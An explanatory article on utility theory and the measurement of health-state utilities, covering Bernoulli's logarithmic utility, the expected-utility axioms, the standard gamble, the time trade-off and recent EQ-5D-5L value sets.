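# Measuring Utility: The Standard Gamble, the Time Trade-Off and the Visual Analogue Scale, and Their Use for Organisations' Money Decisions

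## Utility curves and what it means to measure one

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome of a decision, and a utility curve is the graph of that function. Economists and decision analysts use the numbers to compare options whose results are uncertain. They multiply each outcome's number by its probability, add up the products for each option, and rank the options by their totals. The numbers come from people's answers to questions about what they would choose. Health economists ask such questions to find out how bad it is to live with a disease, and consultants have asked company executives similar ones about money.

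The classic argument for assigning utilities to sums of money, which are already numbers, comes from the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli (1954), in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, first published in Latin in 1738. He imagined a very poor man who comes by a lottery ticket that will pay either 20,000 ducats or nothing, with equal chances, and so pays 10,000 on average. Bernoulli thought the poor man would do well to sell the ticket for 9,000, and that a rich man would be ill-advised to refuse to buy it at that price. If only the average payout mattered, the two men would have to value the ticket alike.

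Bernoulli proposed averaging utility instead of money. He supposed that a small gain adds to a person's utility in inverse proportion to what the person already owns, which makes utility the logarithm of wealth. By this formula, a ticket owner with less than 40,500 ducats of other wealth should sell the ticket for 9,000, while a buyer should have more than 49,500 before paying that much.

The same reasoning explains why people buy insurance. A Petersburg merchant has goods worth 10,000 rubles at sea on a route that loses five ships in a hundred, and the cheapest cover costs 800 rubles. His average loss without cover is 500 rubles, so insuring costs him 300 rubles more on average. By Bernoulli's curve, he should still insure unless he owns more than about 5,043 rubles besides the cargo, and the insurer also gains if his own fortune exceeds about 14,243 rubles.

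Bernoulli assumed the shape of this curve, though, and he knew that it would not fit everyone. A rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom will care more about gaining 2,000 ducats than a poorer man who is free. An adviser who wants one person's curve has to get it from that person.

### Expected utility and its axioms

For an option with possible outcomes x₁ to xₙ, which occur with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the expected utility is

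EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

and a person who follows the theory picks the option with the highest EU. If u(x) is simply x, the formula gives average money again.

Bernoulli offered no proof that utilities should combine in this way. In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern supplied one, starting from four axioms about preferences. Completeness means that, of any two options, the person prefers one or finds them equally good. Transitivity means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Continuity means that if the person ranks B between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to them as having B for sure. Independence means that a preference between two options stays the same when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third option. Anyone whose preferences obey all four axioms chooses as if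 maximising the expected value of some utility function, whether or not they calculate it.

Howard and Matheson (1984), in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, a collection for professional decision advisers, give a version with five axioms and defend the less obvious ones. Someone with circular preferences is a "money pump", because he will pay a little to swap C for B, a little more to swap B for A, and a little more to swap A for C, which he had at the start. Another axiom, which plays much the same role as independence, lets an analyst replace any gamble with a sure thing that the person has called equally good. They gloss it as "do you really mean it?" A third axiom reduces a gamble whose prizes are themselves gambles to its final prizes and their overall chances. They call it the "no fun in gambling" axiom, because suspense has no value under it. A person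 who enjoys the roulette wheel can still satisfy it if the enjoyment counts as part of each prize.

Their short proof shows where utility numbers come from. We first rank all the prizes from best to worst. By continuity, each prize is exactly as good as a gamble that gives the best prize with some probability u and the worst prize otherwise. If we replace every prize in a gamble with its equivalent gamble, only the best and worst prizes remain, and the overall chance of the best one is p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ. A sensible person prefers a larger chance of the best prize, and so prefers the gamble with the larger sum. This sum is the expected-utility formula, and the utilities u in it are probabilities.

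### How one indifference gives one number

Advice about a choice under uncertainty depends on the sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows this with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. If being dry but encumbered has utility 5, getting wet 0, and walking dry with free hands 10, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it 4. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the ranking of outcomes is the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it 4.4, so leaving it is now the better choice.

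The zero and the unit of a utility scale are arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, leaves every comparison between options unchanged. Howard and Matheson compare choosing the zero and unit to fixing two points on a thermometer. An analyst can therefore assign utility 0 to the worst outcome under discussion and utility 1 to the best.

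With the two ends in place, each further number takes one answer. Suppose the worst outcome is nothing and the best is $100, and a person is indifferent between a sure $10 and a gamble with a 0.25 chance of the $100. The two options must have equal expected utility, so

u(10) = 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.25

and the curve has a point at $10. The 0.25 is the person's probability equivalent for $10: the chance of the best outcome that makes the gamble exactly as good as the sure sum. The analyst may also hold the chance fixed and ask for the sure sum. If someone finds $300,000 exactly as good as an even chance of $1 million or nothing, then on a scale from nothing to $1 million the utility of $300,000 is 0.5. Either question looks for an indifference point, the value at which the person finds two options equally good. A handful of such points, with a line or a standard formula such as the exponential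 through them, makes a utility curve.

This procedure does not make one person's utilities comparable with another's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alice's and Bob's utilities each express only that person's preferences, and no preference connects the two sets. Setting both scales to run from 0 to 1 does not change that. Anyone who averages utilities over a population or a board of directors is assuming that they are comparable, which does not follow from the axioms.

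### Certainty equivalent, risk premium and concavity

Howard and Matheson begin their account of risk with a choice between two gambles. One pays $500 if a coin lands heads, and the other pays $10,000 if a pair of dice comes up double one, a chance of 1 in 36. The dice pay more on average, but many people would rather have the coin. For a person whose utility curve has u(0) = 0, u(500) = 0.08 and u(10,000) = 1, the coin has an expected utility of half of 0.08, or 0.04, and the dice have an expected utility of 1/36, or about 0.028, so this person should choose the coin.

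The certainty equivalent measures how much better the coin is, which those two utilities cannot do because their size depends on the arbitrary unit. It is the sure amount that a person finds exactly as good as the gamble, and so the lowest price at which they would sell the gamble if they owned it. On this person's curve $150 has the same utility as the coin, 0.04, so it is the coin's certainty equivalent, and this person would sell the gamble for $151 but not for $149. The risk premium is the average payoff minus the certainty equivalent, which is how much the person would give up on average to avoid the risk.

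| Gamble | Average payoff | Utility | Certainty equivalent | Risk premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin: $500 on heads | $250.00 | 0.040 | $150 | $100.00 |
| Dice: $10,000 on double one | $277.78 | 0.028 | $100 | $177.78 |

A positive risk premium on every gamble means that the utility curve is concave, rising steeply at first and then flattening. On this person's curve $500 has a utility of 0.08, whereas on a straight line from $0 to $10,000 it would have 0.05. Each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, so losing an amount lowers utility more than gaining it would raise it. Bernoulli applied this to fair bets. If a player who owns 100 ducats stakes 50 of them on an even chance, his prospect is worth less than 87 ducats, so the bet costs him more than 13. The same bet costs a player with 200 ducats little more than 6.

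Treating dollars as their own utility can lead to contradictory results when sums are large, as Wakker (2013) shows in *Decision-Principles to Justify Carnap's Updating Method and to Suggest Corrections of Probability Judgments*. Suppose a person would exchange a bet that pays $1 million if some event happens for a sure $300,000, and would accept the same amount for a bet that pays $1 million if the event does not happen. With a straight-line utility, these answers imply that the event and its opposite each have a probability of 0.3, which is impossible because the two must sum to 1. With a concave curve, the event can have a probability of one half, and both answers reflect ordinary caution. A straight line does little harm for small sums, but Wakker adds that small sums give people no reason to think hard about their answers.

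An organisation can use an agreed utility curve instead of asking a manager to state a certainty equivalent for each risky proposal. Without a curve, the manager would have to review every proposal and might give different answers to the same one on different days. Howard and Matheson argue that, with an agreed curve, subordinates can make the choices the manager would have made.

### Utility, value and health

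A utility function is easily confused with a value function, which measures how strongly a person prefers outcomes when no risk is involved. Suppose a person values every extra dollar up to $1 million equally. On a value function running from 0 for nothing to 1 for $1 million, $300,000 has a value of 0.3. The same person may still be indifferent between receiving $300,000 for certain and taking an even chance of $1 million or nothing, in which case the utility of $300,000 is 0.5. The difference between 0.3 and 0.5 reflects the person's dislike of risk itself.

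Researchers disagree on whether people have two utility curves, one for risky choices and one for riskless ones. Expected utility represents all caution as curvature, so it cannot separate a dislike of risk from a declining appetite for money. The health economist Han Bleichrodt (2002), in *A new explanation for the difference between time trade-off utilities…*, notes that some researchers therefore keep separate functions for the two kinds of choice. He uses a single one. If a theory allows people to distort probabilities, it can attribute some of their caution to that distortion, so a person can be averse to risk even if the same curve applies to both kinds of choice. When a method that uses gambles and one that doesn't give different numbers, both may be right if people have two curves, but at least one is wrong if they have only one.

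In health, the outcomes are states such as living with asthma. A health-state utility is the value of living in a state, on a scale where dead is 0 and full health is 1. A state worse than death can have a negative utility. Multiplying the utility by the years spent in the state gives quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, so ten years at 0.7 make 7 QALYs, the same as seven years in full health. Agencies that pay for treatments compare cost per QALY gained. The utilities come mainly from three methods. In the standard gamble, people say what risk of death they would accept to be cured. In the time trade-off, they say how many years in full health would be as good as a longer life in the state. On the visual analogue scale, they mark the state between a worst and a best point.

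### Describing choices and advising on them

Expected utility can describe how people choose or set a standard for how they ought to choose. It often fails as a description. Howard and Matheson offer their axioms only as a statement of how people wish they made decisions, and many advisers who know the theory's failures well still use it in that sense. Bleichrodt discusses three main reasons why people depart from the theory, one of which depends on the idea of a reference point.

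Probability weighting means treating a stated probability p as a different number, w(p). In most experiments people give too much weight to probabilities below about 0.35 and too little to those above it. The reference point is the outcome from which a person counts gains and losses, and it is often the certain option when there is one. Loss aversion means giving a loss from that point more weight than an equal gain. Scale compatibility means giving extra weight to the feature of the options in which the answer is expressed, so a person who must answer in years pays more attention to years than to health.

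These habits matter because measuring a utility means recording people's actual answers, and the habits affect those answers. Some health economists argue for the standard gamble because it rests on expected utility, which they think decisions about health budgets should follow. Bleichrodt objects that measuring utilities and using them to choose between treatments are separate steps, and that expected utility may well be the right guide only for the second. He concludes that the best method is the one whose answers these habits distort least, whether or not it rests on expected utility.

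If a patient names 0.70 as the probability equivalent of a chronic illness but treats a 0.70 chance as if it were 0.55, the utility that fits their preferences is 0.55. An analyst who records 0.70 will credit a cure with 3 QALYs over ten years, when the patient's preferences imply a gain of 4.5.

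## The standard gamble

A standard gamble finds the probability equivalent of a state of health. The respondent imagines a choice between living in the state for certain and having a treatment that will either restore them to full health or kill them. The interviewer varies the treatment's chance of success until the respondent finds the two options equally good, and that chance becomes the state's utility.

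### An interview, step by step

In *Societal preferences for adjuvant melanoma health states*, Middleton, Atkins and colleagues (2017) used the standard gamble to value 14 health states that patients may experience after skin cancer surgery, such as drug side effects or the cancer's return. They interviewed 172 members of the public in the United Kingdom and Australia individually, and published the interviewers' instructions as a *Standard Gamble Interview Script*.

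The respondent first ranks the states from most to least favourable. Each state has a symbol instead of a name, so that the labels do not suggest an order. The interviewer then brings out a chance board. Its left side, Choice A, shows the state with a chance of 100%. Its right side, Choice B, shows a wheel with a yellow part for the chance of perfect health and a blue part for the chance of death.

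The interviewer then asks a practice question about an injured leg that has left the respondent with a limp and unable to run. An operation would cure 90 out of 100 patients and kill the other 10, and nobody can know beforehand which group they will be in. The interviewer resets the wheel to half yellow and half blue and asks where an imaginary arrow would be most likely to stop. The interviewer repeats the explanation for anyone who does not understand the wheel.

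The real questions start at the extremes and close in from both sides, an order researchers call ping-pong. Suppose a respondent's probability equivalent for a state is 0.83. The interviewer offers her a treatment with a 100% chance of perfect health, which she takes, and then one with a 0% chance, which she refuses. The next offers are 95%, 5%, 90%, 10%, 85% and 15%. She takes the treatment at the high figures and keeps the state at the low ones. At 80% she keeps the state, so her answer must lie between 80% and 85%. The interviewer then goes up one point at a time until the respondent says at 83%, the twelfth question, that she cannot choose.

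A respondent who prefers the health state to certain perfect health has to explain why, since they may have misunderstood the task, and one who prefers certain death to the state has to confirm it. Even so, Middleton and colleagues dropped 17 people who had contradicted themselves at least three times, for instance by giving the return of cancer a higher utility than treatment without side effects. The remaining 155 gave treatment without side effects an average utility of 0.89 and the return of cancer 0.62, so on average they would have accepted a 38% risk of death to be rid of the returned cancer.

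Researchers vary the props and the order of the search. *Cognitive impairment and preferences for current health* showed the risk of death on a computer screen as a grid of 100 faces, some of them blacked out. The search can also run in one direction, either down from a certain cure or up from a poor chance of one. Members of the online panel in *A pilot Internet "Value of Health" Panel* worked upwards, because earlier respondents had struggled with ping-pong. *Estimating utility weights and quality-adjusted life year loss*, a Korean study of bowel cancer, started the gamble at 50% and moved in steps of five percentage points.

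### Why the answer counts as a utility

The derivation that Bleichrodt gives takes one equation. Write U(Q, T) for the utility of living T years in state Q, and suppose that it is the product of a utility for health, H(Q), and a utility for length of life, G(T). Full health has H = 1, and death has a utility of 0. If a person is indifferent between T years in state Q and a gamble that gives T years in full health with probability p and death otherwise, then

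H(Q) × G(T) = p × G(T) + (1 − p) × 0

and dividing both sides by G(T) leaves H(Q) = p.

The result does not depend on the length of life people imagine. Robinson, Breckons and colleagues (2025), in *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures*, asked people to imagine ten years in each long-term state, and the respondents in *A comparison of individual and collective decision making* imagined fifty. By the formula, both should give the same state the same utility. The result also does not depend on whether people care more about the next few years than about distant ones, because G already includes any such preference. The time trade-off has to make an assumption about it.

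The formula holds only for people whose preferences obey the axioms of expected utility, since otherwise the gamble is not worth p times one outcome plus 1 − p times the other. The values of health and length of life must also multiply together, so a person who would accept a 30% risk of death to escape a state for ten years must accept the same risk to escape it for forty. Finally, respondents must take the stated chances at face value, rather than treating a promised 90% cure rate as lower.

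Putting zero at death is a convention. *Drop Dead* (2020), a research paper from the Office of Health Economics, describes it as an arbitrary choice from the early days of health valuation, and argues that it makes valuation studies harder to run and to interpret. Any two outcomes can be the ends of the scale, but a score then shows only where a state lies between those two outcomes. The Chinese study *Psychometric properties and comparison of four health utility approaches among myopia patients* asked short-sighted people to consider a treatment that would either give them perfect vision or make them blind, and calculated utility as one minus the risk of blindness they would accept. A score of 0.9 in that study is nine tenths of the way from blindness to perfect vision. It can be used as a health-state utility, on the scale where death is zero, only after someone has valued blindness against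 death.

### Asking for a number or for a series of choices

The myopia researchers asked their patients to name the largest risk they would accept. Asking for the missing number directly is called matching, whereas an interviewer who uses a chance board asks only which of two options the person prefers. If people had fixed preferences, both procedures would reveal the same ones.

People's choices often disagree with their answers to matching questions. In *The role of non-transparent matching methods in avoiding preference reversals*, Sánchez Martínez, Pinto Prades and colleagues describe an experiment by Sumner and Nease in which people chose between 30 more years of life with 10 days of migraine a month and 20 more years with 4 days a month. Most chose the 30 years. But when asked how many migraine days a month would make the 30 years exactly as good as the 20 years with 4 days, most gave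 a number below 10, which implies that 30 years with 10 days is the worse option. Scale compatibility would explain this, because people answered in migraine days and so gave migraine days more weight.

A series of choices ought to avoid the problem, because nobody has to name a number. Sánchez Martínez and colleagues tested this on 250 students at the University of Murcia. The students imagined that they would die within days unless they took one of two treatments. One gave a high chance of surviving in poor health (95%, for example), and the other a low chance (30%) of surviving in fairly good health. Each student chose between the two, and also valued each one separately through a series of choices against a gamble on full health. The chosen treatment should have had the higher value.

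The students were in five groups of 50, and each group got a different kind of series. In three groups the purpose of the series was easy to see. One used ping-pong, another repeatedly halved the remaining interval, and the third showed all the choices at once in a list. For the other two groups, the researchers mixed choices about different treatments, so that students could not easily tell that the questions were narrowing the range around a number.

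Every student did the tasks three times. In the last round, students in the groups with a visible series chose the treatment with the high chance of survival in 52% of direct choices, but their series implied that 71% preferred it. A student's series contradicted the direct choice in 55 cases, and in 54 of these the series favoured that treatment while the direct choice went to the other. The gap was much smaller in the groups with a hidden series, where the treatment got 49% of direct choices and the series implied that 54% preferred it.

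Sánchez Martínez and colleagues conclude that people give probability too much weight when they can see the search narrowing in on a probability. A ping-pong interview that settles one state before moving to the next can therefore distort answers in the same way as matching. They advise researchers to hide the search, but leave open whether hiding it introduces other errors.

The list gave the largest discrepancies, but it suits online surveys. Robinson and colleagues used a list of eleven rows, with the chance of death falling from 100% to 0% in steps of ten percentage points. The software stopped respondents from switching back and forth between the options. This prevents visible contradictions but doesn't make the underlying preferences any clearer. The researchers acknowledge that a list may draw people towards its middle. Of their 302 respondents, 65% said they had fully understood the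 task, and 56% found it at least a little difficult.

### States worse than dead

Some people would rather die than live in certain health states. For them the usual gamble has no indifference point, because they would choose the gamble even if it were sure to end in death. The interviewer instead has to make death the sure option, because it is now the middle outcome. The respondent then chooses between dying and a treatment that gives full health with probability p and the dreaded state otherwise.

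Oliver (2003), in *The internal consistency of the standard gamble*, writes the general rule for any three outcomes: the utility of the middle one equals p times that of the best plus 1 − p times that of the worst. With death in the middle, this becomes

0 = p × 1 + (1 − p) × H(Q), so H(Q) = −p / (1 − p).

A person who would need a 20% chance of full health to risk the state rather than die gives it a utility of −0.25. At 50% the utility is −1, and at 90% it is −9. Someone who would not risk the state unless full health were certain gives it a utility of minus infinity. Utilities above death cannot exceed 1, so a few extreme negative answers would dominate an average. Analysts usually compress the negative scores into a narrower range before averaging, which expected utility theory does not justify.

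In *Measuring Preferences for Health States Worse than Death*, Patrick, Starks and colleagues (1994) put such questions to healthy adults and nursing-home residents. Most respondents thought severe constant pain was better than death, but they rated dementia and coma as equal to or worse than death more often than they did pain. Most of the nursing-home residents could not understand or finish the tasks, although people in their position may face such choices.

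### Mild states and chained gambles

The standard gamble cannot distinguish between mild conditions. In the teaching slides *Methods for Valuing Health in Economic Evaluation*, Oliver points out that people may refuse any risk of death to cure a minor condition. The condition then gets a utility of 1, the same as full health, even though these people would like to be cured. Short-lived conditions are also hard to value this way, since few people can seriously weigh one bad day against immediate death.

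A chained gamble replaces death with an intermediate state, the anchor, which the respondent values separately. Robinson and colleagues used one to value a day on which a patient with a brain tumour has a seizure. Their anchor was a poor state of health taken from the EQ-5D, a standard questionnaire that describes health by mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and mood. Respondents valued the anchor in an ordinary gamble between full health and death, and its average utility was 0.318. They then compared a day with a seizure to a gamble that gave a day in full health with probability p and a day in the anchor state otherwise. If H(A) is the utility of the anchor, the utility of the seizure day is

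H(Q) = p + (1 − p) × H(A).

A person who puts the anchor at 0.318 and answers 0.42 in the second gamble therefore gives the seizure day a utility of 0.60.

The result depends heavily on the anchor. NICE, Britain's health technology agency, recommends a set of values for the questionnaire that puts the same anchor state at 0.100, with which the same answer would give 0.48. Oddly, a day with the mildest kind of seizure had a higher average utility in the study (0.607, by the chained method) than ten years with one such seizure a year (0.504, by the ordinary gamble). The description of the long-term state included worry and social isolation, which may account for the difference, but chaining itself tends to push utilities up.

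Oliver tested this with 30 people from the London School of Economics, using lengths of life in full health instead of illnesses. Suppose someone values 20 more years at 0.7 and 10 more years at 0.4, on a scale where immediate death is 0 and 40 years is 1. To give up a certain 20 years for a gamble between 40 years and 10, this person should ask for a 0.5 chance of the 40 years, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. In most such comparisons, people asked for a higher chance than their earlier answers implied, so the chained utilities were higher than the direct ones. Replacing the best outcome instead of the worst made no significant difference. Earlier studies with illnesses had found the same pattern. Under the independence axiom, the utility of an outcome cannot depend on which gamble the interviewer uses to measure it, so at least one of the two utilities is wrong.

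### Why the answers tend to be too high

Bleichrodt works out what each departure from expected utility does to the answer. With probability weighting, the person treats p as w(p), and the equation for the gamble becomes

H(Q) × G(T) = w(p) × G(T) + (1 − w(p)) × 0

so the utility of the state is w(p) and not p. This is how an answer of 0.70 can stand for a utility of 0.55. Most answers in standard gambles are well above 0.35, in the range where people usually give probabilities too little weight, so the recorded utilities are usually too high. For a state so bad that the answer falls below 0.35, the error runs the other way.

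Loss aversion also raises the answer. Bleichrodt assumes, with some experimental support, that people take the sure state as their reference point, which makes a cure a gain and death a loss. Suppose a person's true utility for the state is 0.6, so that the cure is a gain of 0.4 and death a loss of 0.6. Someone who weighs gains and losses equally is indifferent when p × 0.4 equals (1 − p) × 0.6, which gives p = 0.6, the right answer. If losses count double, p × 0.4 must equal (1 − p) × 1.2, and the answer rises to 0.75.

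The same arithmetic predicts Oliver's result. If this person values a worse state, with a true utility of 0.4, and then uses it as the anchor for the first one, loss aversion distorts both answers. The chained utility comes out at 0.79, higher than the 0.75 from the direct gamble. Oliver found that correcting for loss aversion removed most of the inconsistency in his data, whereas correcting for probability weighting alone made it worse. His sample was small, and he took the size of both corrections from experiments with money, so this is weak evidence that loss aversion distorts answers more than probability weighting does. He also warns that the reference point may vary, since some of his young respondents may have seen even 40 more years of life as a loss.

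Scale compatibility could push the answer to a standard gamble up or down. The answer is a probability, so people are expected to pay extra attention to the three probabilities in the question. Extra attention to the certainty of the sure state or to the risk of death makes the sure state relatively more attractive, so the person asks for a higher p. Extra attention to the chance of a cure makes the treatment more attractive and lowers p. Bleichrodt treats scale compatibility as separate from probability weighting, because its effect should vanish if people answered in another unit, such as years, while probability weighting would remain.

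Together these effects make the average utility from a standard gamble too high. Individuals vary a good deal, and Bleichrodt does not expect his predictions to hold for every one of them.

### Replacing the sure option with a second gamble

If the sure state causes much of the trouble, an interviewer can use the risk-risk version of the question, in which both options are gambles. For example, one treatment might leave the patient in state Q with probability 0.9 and kill them otherwise, while the other might restore full health with probability p and kill them otherwise. Under expected utility, indifference means that 0.9 × H(Q) = p, so an answer of p = 0.63 gives Q a utility of 0.70. Someone who answers 0.70 in the ordinary gamble should therefore answer 0.63 here.

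Dolan, Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995), in *Risk-risk versus standard gamble procedures for measuring health state utilities*, found that the standard gamble gave substantially higher utilities than the risk-risk procedure. They took the gap as evidence against the axioms. A strong preference for the certain option would produce the gap, and they consider status quo bias among the possible reasons. They also allow that risk-risk questions may be harder to answer, in which case the lower utilities are not necessarily better.

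### Is the gamble the right instrument?

Many health economists have called the standard gamble the gold standard for measuring utility, because it rests on expected utility theory. YHEC's *Standard gamble* (2016), a reference page from a health economics consultancy in York, argues for using it in decisions that involve risk, as medical decisions nearly always do.

Bleichrodt replies that measuring utilities is a separate, descriptive step, and that biased answers lead to a biased allocation of money. He also argues that if respondents obeyed expected utility, the standard gamble could never fit their preferences worse than the time trade-off, because it requires no assumption about how they value length of life. Several studies have found that it fits worse.

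Other researchers would correct the standard gamble rather than abandon it. Wakker and Stiggelbout (1995), in *Explaining Distortions in Utility Elicitation through the Rank-Dependent Model for Risky Choices*, agree that a general dislike of gambling inflates the utility of impaired health, but they argue that riskless methods lack validity for risky decisions. They propose correcting the answers for probability weighting. Oliver also wants a method that involves risk, because he thinks utilities should reflect people's attitudes to risk, but he would correct for loss aversion instead.

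The disagreement is about how much of the caution in people's answers is a considered attitude to risk, which a health service might want to respect, and how much comes from how the question is asked. Chained and direct gambles give different results, as do risk-risk and ordinary ones, so at least some of the caution comes from the question. An analyst can correct for that part only by knowing how strongly people weight probabilities and losses when their health is at stake, and Oliver had to borrow his figures from gambles over money. Bleichrodt suspects that the time trade-off may have the smaller total error, because its errors run in both directions and can partly cancel.

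## The time trade-off

In a time trade-off, people give up years of life instead of accepting a risk of death. A respondent compares ten years in a given state of health with a smaller number of years in full health, and the interviewer varies the smaller number until the two lives seem equally good. If the respondent finds eight healthy years as good as ten years with severe asthma, the asthma has a utility of 8/10, or 0.8.

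George Torrance, Warren Thomas and David Sackett introduced the time trade-off in 1972, in *A Utility Maximization Model for Evaluation of Health Care Programs*. It came out of operations research. According to *A Generalized Measurement Model to Quantify Health*, it was attractive because interviewers could administer it more easily than the standard gamble, which requires people to think about probabilities.

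### From years to a utility

In the notation of the last section, a person who finds T₁ years in state Q exactly as good as T₂ years in full health has

H(Q) × G(T₁) = G(T₂), so H(Q) = G(T₂) / G(T₁).

In the standard gamble, G cancels because every survivor lives equally long. In the time trade-off, the two lives differ in length, so G stays in the formula. The usual score, T₂/T₁, is correct only if G(T) = T, meaning that the tenth year adds as much as the first. This condition also implies that people would give up the same share of any lifetime, so someone who would trade 2 years out of 10 would also trade 4 out of 20.

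Most studies use a time horizon of ten years. *The time horizon matters* suggests that researchers chose it to match the Measurement and Valuation of Health study, which valued the EQ-5D questionnaire for Britain in the 1990s.

*Introducing the composite time trade-off* (Janssen, Oppe and colleagues, 2013) describes the interview that later became the international standard. A green bar on a computer screen shows Life A, ten years in full health followed by death. A blue bar shows Life B, ten years with the health problems listed in a box. The respondent says which life is better, and the computer changes the length of Life A. Before starting, the interviewer explains the task with the example of living in a wheelchair.

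In a trial of the method in Rotterdam, 121 people valued ten health states each. The median respondent needed seven choices and just over a minute per state. Nearly everyone found the instructions clear, but 60% had difficulty deciding exactly where the two lives became equal. The shortest period people can trade in the current version is six months, so scores change in steps of 0.05.

### States worse than dead

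The ordinary question cannot give a negative score, because nobody can live for fewer than zero years. The British study of the 1990s therefore asked people first whether they would rather die at once than live in the state. Those who preferred death got a different question. They compared immediate death with a life that began with 10 − x years in the state and ended with x years in full health. At the indifference point,

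0 = (10 − x) × H(Q) + x, so H(Q) = −x / (10 − x).

A person who would need nine years of full health to make up for one year in a health state gives that state a utility of −9. *Canadian Valuation of EQ-5D Health States* used the same question in three-month steps, so its lowest possible score was −39, for three months in the state followed by nine years and nine months of full health. The researchers followed the usual practice and replaced each negative score v with v/(1 − v), which turns −39 into −0.975. By the formula above, the replacement equals −x/10. It keeps negative scores above −1, but Janssen and colleagues call such rules arbitrary, and different rules give different average utilities from the same answers.

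The question also changed the time spent in the bad state from one choice to the next, whereas the question for better states kept it at ten years. *The effects of lead time and visual aids in TTO valuation* points to a gap around zero in the British scores, which suggests that people may have approached the two questions differently.

A lead time avoids dividing by a shrinking number. The interviewer adds ten years of full health to the start of Life B, which now has ten good years followed by ten years in the bad state. Life A has up to ten years of full health. If the respondent finds x healthy years equal to Life B, and every year counts the same,

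x = 10 + 10 × H(Q), so H(Q) = (x − 10) / 10.

Someone who would accept only six healthy years to avoid the bad decade at the end gives the state a utility of −0.4. Someone who would give up all ten healthy years gives it the lowest possible score, −1. The formula also assumes that the value of the bad decade doesn't depend on the good one before it.

Researchers first hoped to use a lead time for every health state, good or bad. Janssen and colleagues report poor results from two large trials of this approach, one with group sessions in four countries and one online. People gave up more time when the lead time was longer, and many used up the whole lead time for states that were clearly not severe. In the online trial, over 60% of answers came after four choices or fewer, and many of these rated fairly mild states as equal to death.

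In the composite time trade-off, everyone answers the ordinary question first, and only respondents who would give up all ten years go on to the lead-time question. Scores can range from −1 to 1. In Rotterdam the average score was 0.946 for slight difficulty in walking and −0.104 for a state with extreme problems in every area except self-care. Answers for severe states still bunched at 0 and −1.

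### The current protocol and the newest value sets

The EuroQol Group, which owns the EQ-5D, built a standard interview for the EQ-5D-5L around the composite question. This version of the questionnaire offers five answers for each aspect of health, from "no problems" to "extreme problems", and so has 3,125 possible states. A national sample values a few dozen of them, and a statistical model estimates the values of the others. Together they form a value set, a table that turns any patient's answers into a utility.

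England was among the first countries to use the interview, in a study of 996 people. *UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2023) lists the problems reviewers found in the study. Scores clustered at the values that are easiest to reach (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1), some people scored worse health states above better ones, and the 48 interviewers did not all follow the script. NICE declined to use the English values and told analysts to convert five-level answers to the values from the 1990s.

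EuroQol then revised the interview, and *Factors associated with health state valuations*, a 2026 paper from Jordan, still gives version 2.1 as the latest. The question and the formulas are the same, but the supervision is much tighter. Every respondent now practises on one state better than dead and one worse than dead. At the end, the computer shows respondents the ranking that their scores imply, and they can mark any score they would reconsider. Under the plan for a new British study, an interviewer who broke the protocol in 40% or more of the interviews would have all their data discarded and have to retrain.

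The English study had combined the time trade-off with a discrete choice experiment, in which people pick the better of two described states. Reviewers had criticised the combined model, so the British team based its new values on the time trade-off alone.

*A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 1,200 adults, 92% of them by video. The worst state has a utility of −0.57, close to the −0.59 of the 1990s, but the utilities of better states differ considerably from the old ones. The Office of Health Economics notes in *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* that the new utilities are higher on average and closer together, especially for mild and moderate states. Anxiety, depression and problems with usual activities now count for more, while mobility and self-care count for less.

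Higher utilities for ill health raise the value of prolonging life in ill health and lower the value of improving health. Suppose the utility of a chronic illness rises from 0.5 to 0.6. A drug that gives a patient one more year with the illness then produces 0.6 QALYs instead of 0.5, while a drug that cures the illness for a year produces 0.4 instead of 0.5. NICE's question-and-answer page *The EQ-5D-5L* reports this pattern in 37 past appraisals. Under the new values, cancer drugs became more cost-effective, while drugs for other diseases that improved quality of life without affecting survival became less cost-effective. NICE confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt the new values (Lamb, 2026, *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, a page from the drug industry's British trade association).

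NICE describes the British as less willing than before to give up years of life to escape poor health. It adds that the comparison also reflects a new questionnaire, a better interview and a different statistical model, and nobody can say how much of the change each of these accounts for. Comparisons between countries have the same difficulty. *A Methodological Review of Valuation Studies for the EQ-5D-5L* (Vasan Thakumar, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 45 national studies of the five-level questionnaire, 60% of which combined the composite question with a choice experiment. The utility of the worst state ranged from −1.492 to −0.025. Values below −1 are possible because a model can treat a score of −1 as "−1 or lower", or draw on the choice experiment. Countries are still adding studies, including Nigeria (Yusuf, Ardo and colleagues, *The EQ-5D-5L valuation study in Nigeria*, 2026).

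### When later years count for less

Many people care more about the next few years than about distant ones. An extra year of life always comes at the end, so for these people each extra year adds less than the one before, and G is concave. Bleichrodt shows that the time trade-off then gives a score that is too low. (The caption of his diagram says "upwards", but his text and his proof are right.)

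Take G(T) = T^0.7, and a person who gives up 2 of 10 years. The usual score is 0.80, but the utility that fits this person's preferences is

H(Q) = 8^0.7 / 10^0.7 = 4.29 / 5.01 = 0.86.

This person gave up the last two years, which made up less than a fifth of the total value. Checking whether people give up a constant share of their time would not reveal the error, because a person with this curve would also give up 4 years out of 20.

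The error has the opposite direction for states worse than dead. With a lead time, the healthy years that a person gives up come early and the bad decade comes late. If G is not a straight line, the formula becomes

H(Q) = [G(x) − G(10)] / [G(20) − G(10)].

Suppose the same person finds five healthy years equal to Life B. The usual score is −0.50, but the utility is −0.62, because the person gave up valuable early years to avoid a bad period much later. The lowest score, −1, corresponds to a utility of −1.60. Applying a single discount rate to everyone would therefore raise the scores of good states and lower those of bad ones.

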